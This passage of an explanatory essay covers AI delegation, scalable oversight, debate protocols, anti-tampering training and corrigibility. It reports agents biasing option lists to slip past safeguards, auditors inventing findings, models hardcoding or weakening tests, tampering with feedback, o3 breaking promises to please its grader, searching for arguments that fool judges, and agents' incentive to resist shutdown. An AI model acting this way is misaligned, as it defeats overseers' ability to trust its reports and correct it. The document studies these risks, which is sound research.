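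Within an interval of length L, the person's average loss is L²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability L. The overall average loss is therefore the sum of L³/12 over the intervals. With b = 0.1, this is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. With b = 0.3, it is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the person hands the decision over instead, and budgets above 1 are possible, the adviser always chooses θ + b and the person loses b².

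A third option is to let the adviser choose the action up to a limit, which is best set at 1 − b. The adviser then chooses the action it prefers when θ is low and the limit when θ is high, and the average loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

| What the person does | Average loss, bias 0.1 | Average loss, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the decision and listens | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Hands the decision over | 0.010 | 0.090 |
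| Hands it over with an upper limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the smaller bias, keeping the decision leads to about three times the loss of giving it up, because the person avoids the adviser's bias but loses most of its knowledge. Handing the decision over without a limit is better than keeping it until the bias reaches about 0.29. Handing it over with a limit is better than either alternative in each column. This is a small example of the weaker form of the split, in which the allowed set contains every budget up to the limit.

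In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein proves in a more general setting that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for its advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever will be approved, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

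Vetoes are more useful in some other models. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, mention one in which a veto helps because it discourages the agent from proposing poor projects, and another in which the principal carefully chooses what happens after a veto. Aghion and Tirole describe a different compromise, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can reverse its action at a cost, so she intervenes only when the stakes are high enough. This can work when the agent edits a draft, but not when it sends a confidential one, because the disclosure can't be reversed.

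### When the person can only say yes or no

People who supervise agents often just approve or reject a proposal. Garfagnini and colleagues show that this changes how keeping the decision compares with delegating it. If the person has no information of their own and the advice influences the decision at all, keeping the decision leads to the same outcome as delegating it. If the adviser is too biased to be worth following, keeping the decision is better.

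In one version of their model, good and bad projects are equally likely. The person gains 1 by approving a good project and loses 2 by approving a bad one. The adviser sees a signal between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good projects. A person who could see the signal would approve whenever it was at least 2/3. An adviser who gets an extra benefit of 1 from each approved good project recommends approval whenever the signal is at least 1/2.

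The person still does best by following every recommendation, because approved projects remain profitable on average. But they now approve 25% of bad projects instead of 11%. They would keep following the adviser until its extra benefit reached 3, and would then reject everything. The approval button makes a difference only if the adviser is so biased that the person stops following its recommendations.

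The result is more favorable to human oversight when the person has some independent information. Garfagnini and colleagues show that the person then does better to keep the decision and listen to the agent than to look at their own evidence first and hand over the cases that remain unclear. In both this model and Aghion and Tirole's, a person's right to decide is worth more when they have another source of information. Debate between advisers is one way to provide it.

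Listening to an expert's advice can also work better than delegating the decision when information is expensive. *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2011) models an expert who has to pay for each piece of evidence. The person can threaten to ignore a poorly researched report, which may lead the expert to do more research than the person would have paid for. When the expert's bias and the research costs are moderate, the benefit of the extra research outweighs the loss from what the expert leaves out. This advantage may not carry over to AI agents, because the person who wants the advice usually also pays for the computation.

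### When the bias is unknown or errors are catastrophic

The case for delegation assumes that the person knows how biased the agent is. Nobody can currently measure a language model's bias in this sense, and it may differ between tasks. Garfagnini and colleagues cite Ottaviani's earlier finding that uncertainty about the bias can make listening better than delegating.

In the budget example, a little uncertainty about the agent's bias is enough to make delegation worse than ignoring the agent. If the bias is 0.1 with probability 90% and 1 with probability 10%, the person's average loss from delegating is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The average loss from ignoring the agent and always choosing 0.5 is 0.083. Delegation would still be worse if the chance of the larger bias were only 8%.

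An upper limit of 0.9 removes most of this risk. The badly biased agent always chooses 0.9, so its average loss is 0.243 instead of 1, and the expected loss from delegating falls to about 0.032. The person needs to know in which direction the agent might be biased, but not which kind of agent they have. An agent that secretly wanted smaller budgets would require a lower limit as well.

The model also doesn't account for catastrophic errors. An agent with a known bias of 0.1 is never wrong by more than 0.1 in the model, whereas an AI agent could give excellent advice for months and then recommend something disastrous, either by mistake or because it has a hidden aim. Its good record would make the person more likely to accept that recommendation. Good average results over many decisions are little evidence that the person could withstand the worst one. An earlier version of Dessein's paper,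 *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2000), notes that the benefits of delegation vary with how risk-averse the principal is.

These objections also apply to advice. If the person follows nearly every recommendation, formal authority offers little protection from a disastrous one, including one about whether to shut the agent down. Limits that hold regardless of what the agent recommends are more reliable, provided the person can set them without the agent's help.

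### Control over the options

A person may not know the options until the agent lists them. Suppose ten suppliers would be acceptable, and the agent wants the person to pick the one they would rank sixth. It can present only that supplier and the two they would rank eighth and ninth. The person compares the three carefully and freely chooses the sixth. All ten suppliers were in the allowed set, so a check on the final order would find nothing wrong.

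Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that whoever chooses which hypotheses and evidence a scientist sees can shape the decision without the right to approve it. They say human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, try to take control of the options away from the agent. The researchers work at the Spanish bank Grupo Santander. In their design, the agent scores options and writes reasons for and against each, while ordinary software does the rest:

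1. A fixed program generates the list of candidates, including more than the task needs. The agent can't add or remove any.
2. The agent scores each candidate on usefulness, risk and stability.
3. A second program removes candidates that break a rule or score too low, keeps a variety of the others, and draws the final list by a weighted lottery. The agent can't see the random numbers in advance.
4. A last check blocks any candidate that lacks required disclosures or arguments on both sides, and shuffles the order.

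The tests of the design covered 15 tasks in fraud detection, payment monitoring and business reviews, where the candidates were AI tools for finance. The agent used five strategies to favor certain candidates. An attack counted as successful if it biased what the system presented without triggering a block.

With every safeguard on, 45% of attacks succeeded. Removing the rule that enforced variety raised this to 57%. Across all tested configurations, exaggerating a candidate's scores worked 83% of the time, giving every candidate a score just above the cutoff worked 75% of the time, and slanting the written reasons worked 30% of the time. Attempts to influence the order never worked, because the software shuffled it. Two stricter configurations stopped every attack, but only by blocking all output.

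The agent still sets the scores, which is the design's weak point. It can't delete a candidate, but it can score one below the cutoff, and the software will then usually remove it. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that their design prevents an agent from guaranteeing an outcome, though not from making one much more likely. The evidence for even this is limited, because they ran few trials, drew on a small pool of candidates, and reported no results for an ordinary system without the safeguards. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how much the biased lists would have changed anyone's decision.

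### Recommendations an adviser won't make

The company that trained the adviser also influences which recommendations a person receives. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tests how easily a model changes its recommendation when the circumstances change. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fits the values AI companies train into their models and another that favors a business goal. In one dilemma, tests at a food plant show contamination below the legal limit but rising. The company can stop production and find the source, which fits the trained values, or keep producing and monitor the levels.

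Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without pressure, and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure toward the business option: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis, and strong competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that had initially favored the first option chose the business option most of the time. The table counts each combination of dilemma and pressure separately.

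| Model | Dilemmas where it initially favored the trained values | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama models differ only in the later training, so they provide the best evidence that this training causes the rigidity. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. A company's choice of model may therefore partly determine what its managers hear.

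Park describes the range of possible recommendations mathematically. Let p₀ be the probability that a model picks its preferred option without pressure. To reverse the recommendation, pressure has to bring this probability below one half. The model's behavior must then shift by at least

½ ln(½ / p₀) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p₀))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0.51 for p₀ = 0.9 and 2.76 for p₀ = 0.999, so a nearly certain recommendation is much harder to overturn. In the trained Llama model, reversals became rarer as the divergence rose.

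A second test asked the two Llama models to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The models put shareholders first in 69% of rankings before the training and 28% after it, while customers came first in 8% before and 42% after. Overall, the rankings remained about as far from treating the groups equally as before. A manager who takes such a ranking as neutral advice is adopting someone else's priorities.

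Park sees this rigidity mainly as a loss of control for the organization using the model. It can also be a safeguard, since a model that won't recommend ignoring contamination when its user is under pressure may also be harder to manipulate with planted text. The study tried only three brief kinds of pressure, which is too few to establish Park's claim that better prompting cannot solve the problem. It also measured only what models recommend, so it doesn't show what managers do with the recommendations.

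### How people choose an AI adviser

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied the people who receive the advice. They measured the values of 121 participants with a questionnaire. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work, along with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favored, but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another gave reasons that matched the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

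Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but made the opposite recommendation. They picked it 40% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched only their recommendation and 8 points more often than the one that matched both. An adviser could therefore appeal to people by citing their values while recommending something those values don't favor. But the study measured which adviser people preferred, not whether they would have followed its advice.

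The researchers then asked participants to imagine using the same advisers for new tasks. Participants declined to use any of them 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf, which meant giving up formal authority. If people usually follow the advice they ask for, their reluctance to delegate does little to protect their real authority.

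Park and colleagues review earlier experiments suggesting that advice changes people's decisions. AI advice has influenced people's moral judgments even when the advice was inconsistent. Explanations have made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct. AI suggestions have changed what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even when people had the final say over the text.

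### The November 2026 dispute

A public dispute began in late November 2026 over whether people should deliberately hand decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.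 Anthropic replied that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

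The argument for handing over life-critical decisions resembles Dessein's result and depends on similar conditions. The system's aims must be close to people's own, and people must have good grounds for believing that they are. Amodei's distinction concerns formal authority, which a society can keep by law. Real authority could still shift if officials came to rely on advice they couldn't evaluate. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would mean E was close to zero, and a well-informed AI adviser would control nearly every decision that people formally made.

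## Judging work the overseer cannot fully check

An official who can't evaluate the advice they receive has only formal authority. AI developers face a version of this problem during training, when they have to score answers they could not have produced and may not be able to check. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of doing this. In most of these methods, the overseer sets the question, chooses the judge, and controls the verdict and the resulting reward, while the AI supplies only answers and arguments.

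This looks like the split in the email task, with the verdict in the place of the recipient. The verdict determines which behavior the reward strengthens, so it belongs to the route, and the answer is content. But the web page had no legitimate reason to influence who received the email, whereas an answer ought to influence its own verdict. If q is the question, c the answer with its arguments, and J the judge, then

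verdict = J(q, c)

The strict form of the split would require the same verdict for every c, which would make judging pointless. The weaker form is easy to satisfy because the verdict comes from a set the overseer fixed in advance, such as "accept" and "reject". It gives little protection, because J can still accept a wrong answer. Keeping the verdict is therefore enough only if J rarely accepts wrong answers, including those a model produces because J is likely to accept them.

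Accepting a bad report also does more harm in training than in a single decision, because rewarding it makes the model more likely to write similar reports for everyone who uses it.

### Searching for an argument that fools the judge

Suppose each wrong argument has a 2% chance of convincing a fixed judge. That sounds like a good judge. But if a model can try n independent arguments, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

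1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

With 100 arguments, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table shows how the result changes with the judge's error rate.

| Chance that one wrong argument succeeds | 10 arguments | 100 arguments | 1,000 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 100 arguments, the judge could accept only about one wrong argument in 2,000.

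Real arguments are not independent, so rewording one a hundred times achieves nothing if the judge recognizes its flaw in every wording. In reinforcement learning, though, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so one lucky success makes similar arguments more common. The rewritten injections that got past the classifier PIGuard came from this kind of search. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers that training has selected for winning its approval. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that optimizing a learned reward model too far can lower scores under a separate reference reward.

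Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem while training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviors, which they had planted in those models' instructions. At first they scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings looked or with a yes-or-no reward. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established.

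They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, a method that was harder to exploit. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With these models making up half the training, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for the quality of its investigations. The much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for quality.

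Comparison may help more generally, since *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* also cites evidence that judges spot suspicious rewards more reliably when they compare attempts than when they review each one alone. But Rosu and Wang planted the behaviors themselves, so they could tell a real finding from an invented one. Someone judging work with no known answer might not notice that the reward had failed.

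### Work that is hard to produce but easy to check

Searching for a way past the judge is harmless if no wrong answer can pass. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. A model could propose a million wrong pairs, and the judge could reject every one by multiplying. The error rate in the formula is then zero, so the chance that a wrong answer passes is also zero for any n.

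Computer-checked proofs apply this to much harder problems. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. Lean, which checked Garby and colleagues' theorem about LLMbda, is one such program. How persuasive the proof sounds doesn't affect the result. An overseer can accept a proof they don't understand from a model they don't trust, as long as the checker is sound and they have approved every assumption the proof relies on.

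The overseer still has to know what the proof proves. If the model also translates the question into the formal language, it might prove an easier theorem than the one the overseer had in mind. The proof would pass the check, but the model would have influenced the question as well as the answer. Reading the formal statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, so it makes sense to have a person check the statement.

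Software tests are a weaker check because they cover only some inputs. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding test cases among the unintended things current models routinely do to score well, and in Vaid's experiments this sort of cheating spread between agents. Checks can also reject correct work. When a verifier does this to math answers, it can deprive a model of useful feedback.

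Many questions have no such check. If someone asks where to go on vacation and the model answers "Alaska", they can't tell from the answer alone whether there was a better one. To check, they would have to compare Alaska with every other destination, which is roughly the work they wanted to avoid.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose having a second model look for the better answer. Training works as follows:

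1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer. They may agree.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

In the vacation example, Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two models select as decisive, not every argument for and against each place.

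The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a model that has learned to play well will be honest, because any lie gives its opponent a way to win. Irving and colleagues stress that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

They also give a theoretical argument for why debate could extend a judge's reach. Replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. What the judge can decide then depends on how many moves the models make:

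- **No moves, H(q).** The judge answers alone. This covers the class P, the problems that are easy to solve.
- **One move, ∃x H(q, x).** A model supplies an answer x, and the judge checks it. This covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check.
- **Two moves, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).** Alice must find an x that the judge accepts whatever reply y Bob gives.
- **A polynomial number of moves.** Alternating in this way covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

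Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number remains.

| Range | Alice's count | True count |
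|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check a few sums and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Four splits are enough for 16 numbers, and 100 are enough for 2¹⁰⁰, which is far too many for anyone to count. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) looks at how much of the debate a judge has to read. For problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds at most a roughly constant number of bits.

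These results assume that the models play optimally and that the judge answers the final small question correctly. Irving and colleagues tested a simple version in which mistakes were possible, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw only those pixels and chose between the two digits. The honest debater got credit for an image only if the judge chose its digit over each of the nine wrong ones.

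| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit accounted for about half of the gain with 6 pixels and more than two-thirds with 4, although this procedural rule needs no skill from the judge. The judge was still especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one couldn't show the blank area that would have ruled out an 8. Adding an opponent doesn't prevent a judge's errors if the opponent has no way to demonstrate them.

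The experiment also favored honesty because the debaters could reveal only true pixels, whereas statements in an ordinary debate can be false. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or learning which questions they can't judge reliably. Because human time is expensive, they also suggest training a model to predict the verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The model would be easier to consult than a person, but that would also make it easier to search for arguments that exploit its mistakes.

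In the earlier calculation, an opponent that exposes 95% of the arguments that would have fooled the judge lowers the error rate from 2% to 0.1%. The chance of a successful lie in 100 attempts falls from 87% to about 10%. But the remaining arguments are ones that both the judge and the opponent tend to miss, and further training will favor them. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models debated and usually also judged gave some positive results on standard datasets, but they do not establish how well debate works when the gap between debaters and judge is much larger.

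### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob knew which half to challenge only because he could count the primes in it. The original theory allows this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Real models have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 subclaims that together would prove it. Exactly one is false. Bob knows there is a mistake, but neither he nor Alice can find it. Under the original rules he has to choose one subclaim to challenge, and by guessing he picks the false one 1% of the time. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it arose naturally in experiments Barnes described in 2020. Telling the judge to distrust long arguments wouldn't solve it, because an honest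 argument with 100 true steps may look exactly the same.

An earlier reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), gives a protocol in which the honest side can win with limited computation. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could judge at every point. For a large change to a program, they would have to document how and why each piece of the code works, which would lose much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

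Prover-estimator debate keeps the short path through the argument but changes who chooses it:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what is left.

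Alice now has to find a mistake. In the example, Bob can give every subclaim a probability of 99%. Since one in 100 subclaims is false and Alice doesn't know which, she has no particular probability to object to. If neither side can find a flaw in the probabilities, Bob wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also always win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion.

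Alice's 100 subclaims fail this condition because her conclusion needs all of them. If each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 100 × 1%, or 100%. If the conclusion needs only any 90 of the 100, the expected number of false subclaims is still one, but the conclusion loses its support only if 11 or more are false, and the chance of that is at most 1/11, or about 9%. Bob can then have some doubt about every step and still have good reason to accept the conclusion. Software has the same difference between a program that is correct only if every line is correct and one with enough overlapping tests that the verdict doesn't depend on any single test.

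The stability condition limits how useful the method is, not how safe. A true claim that has only unstable arguments will lose, because the protocol can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated false ones. It is unclear how many important questions this excludes. Long mathematical proofs look like a bad fit because every step matters, unless a checker can verify the steps. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional instead of marginal probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects this, but winning "on average" still allows occasional wrong verdicts, which matters if one of them could be disastrous.

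A debate can also be harmful even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can be honest and follow the rules while the transcript still discloses information it shouldn't. An overseer who controls only the verdict can't control who reads the transcript or what they learn from it.

### Cutting the path from an agent's influence to its reward

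Debate is meant to make the judge harder to fool. Some training methods instead limit how an agent can benefit from influencing the judge or the situation the judge will later see.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato and colleagues consider agents that can interfere with their own feedback. Normally the overseer approves or disapproves of the action the agent has just taken. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and the overseer gives feedback on another, which the algorithm samples separately from the same set of options.

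Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper with the feedback channel, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. If the feedback always concerns the action taken, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent instead takes each action half the time and the feedback concerns a separately chosen action, tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, which keeps the 1-point difference in the approval they deserve.

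The same reasoning works for the policy-gradient updates common in reinforcement learning. Let a be the action taken, ã the action the feedback is about, f(ã) the honest approval, h(a) the distortion, and π the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action. Then

E[(f(ã) + h(a)) ∇ log π(ã)] = E[f(ã) ∇ log π(ã)]

The distortion drops out because a and ã are independent and ∇ log π(ã) averages to zero. A distortion that depended on ã would not drop out. An agent would therefore still gain from persuading its overseer that tampering is good, because this would raise the score for tampering rather than every score equally. Decoupling helps more against a damaged feedback channel than against a misleading argument.

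Uesato and colleagues tested the method in simulated 3D environments where agents could tamper with their feedback. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, with approval of the action just taken, and with a penalty from a neural network trained to detect tampering. They used an agent with incorruptible feedback as the ideal. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to tamper, while decoupled agents largely avoided it and still learned the task.

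*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, addresses plans that take several steps. Its name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to set up a situation now that will fool the judge later. MONA removes that credit. Each action a in situation s earns only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

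where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer at the time.

In one of the experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that even wrong programs passed. With MONA, the later reward could not reinforce writing easy tests, and the model didn't learn to do this.

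MONA has a drawback when the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. If the overseer fails to see the value of a good first step, that step earns no extra reward, even if it would have led to a better result later. MONA also doesn't stop a model from fooling the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a trade that gives up no existing protection and turns multi-step cheating into single-step cheating, which is easier to deal with. Single-step cheating remains unsolved, since the search calculation applies to each step.

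Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, instead directs what the model learns from a detected cheat into a designated set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. This prevented cheating, including some kinds the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The researchers tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

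### Models that learn what the grader wants

Even a grader that is nearly always right may not teach a model to pursue the task itself. A model that does what the developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts artificially. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it in three steps:

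1. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which state that the grader prefers one option and some other authority prefers the opposite.
2. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each chooses a given option.

Most of the tests used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. If R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often a model chooses option f when the grader G prefers it and the other authority D doesn't, the measure is

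Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Using two opposed authorities matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too.

They first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

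They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, all before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late stages, whichever other authority the grader conflicted with. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

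Another test replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
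|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, and that alone seems to have made the models more honest.

The late model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted that, so control over the reward did give control over its behavior. But when OpenAI's leadership and the grader wanted different things, the model mostly followed what it believed the grader wanted. An overseer therefore controls such a model only where it expects to be graded, and only as well as the grader reflects what the overseer wants. Good results on a safety test then show mainly that the model recognized what the test rewards.

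Models that had learned to cheat were even more sensitive. On one choice of programming style, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit flaws in its rewards shifted by 86. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's average shift from 2 to 15 points.

The effect may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. The amount and kind of training may explain the difference, but nobody has yet isolated which features of the o3 run mattered.

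A simple calculation suggests what to look for. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in a share p of its attempts, and those attempts earn R₁ on average while the others earn R₀. The average reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, and training to increase it changes the log-odds of p at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

An agent's habit of asking what the grader wants grows whenever it is rewarded, though slowly while it is rare. Variety in the training tasks can speed it up. With 10,000 updates on one kind of task, this general habit and a trick that works only on that task can both benefit from every update. If the same updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialized trick gets only 100, while the general habit may still benefit from all 10,000.

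Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 3, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring such pressures. The framework describes why a trait becomes more or less common during training, and the paper tests it on several training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

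When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually add training tasks on which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behavior. But a model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards will do so on the new tasks too, and will score as well as a model with the intended goal, so the reward can't distinguish the two.

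## Keeping the power to stop and correct an agent

If rewards can't reveal that a model has learned the wrong goal, its overseer may discover the problem only after the model has started work. The overseer then needs to be able to stop and change the model. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts being stopped or changed without resisting or manipulating the people who make that decision.

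To apply the split here, the overseer keeps the stop button and the right to modify the agent, while the agent supplies reports on its work. Write c for those reports and e for whatever the overseer learns from other sources. Then

stop or continue = D(c, e)

The decision to press the stop button, like a verdict on an answer, should depend on what the agent reports, so the strict form of the split would defeat the purpose. An agent could undermine the arrangement by interfering with the button or by sending reports that give nobody a reason to press it.

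### Conditions for a correctable agent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, say that a corrigible agent must at least:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the damage
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it creates other agents or modifies itself

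The ban on manipulation and deception applies to what the agent says, while the other conditions mostly protect the overseer's control of the shutdown button. An agent has a reason to violate all of these conditions, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running and keeps that goal.

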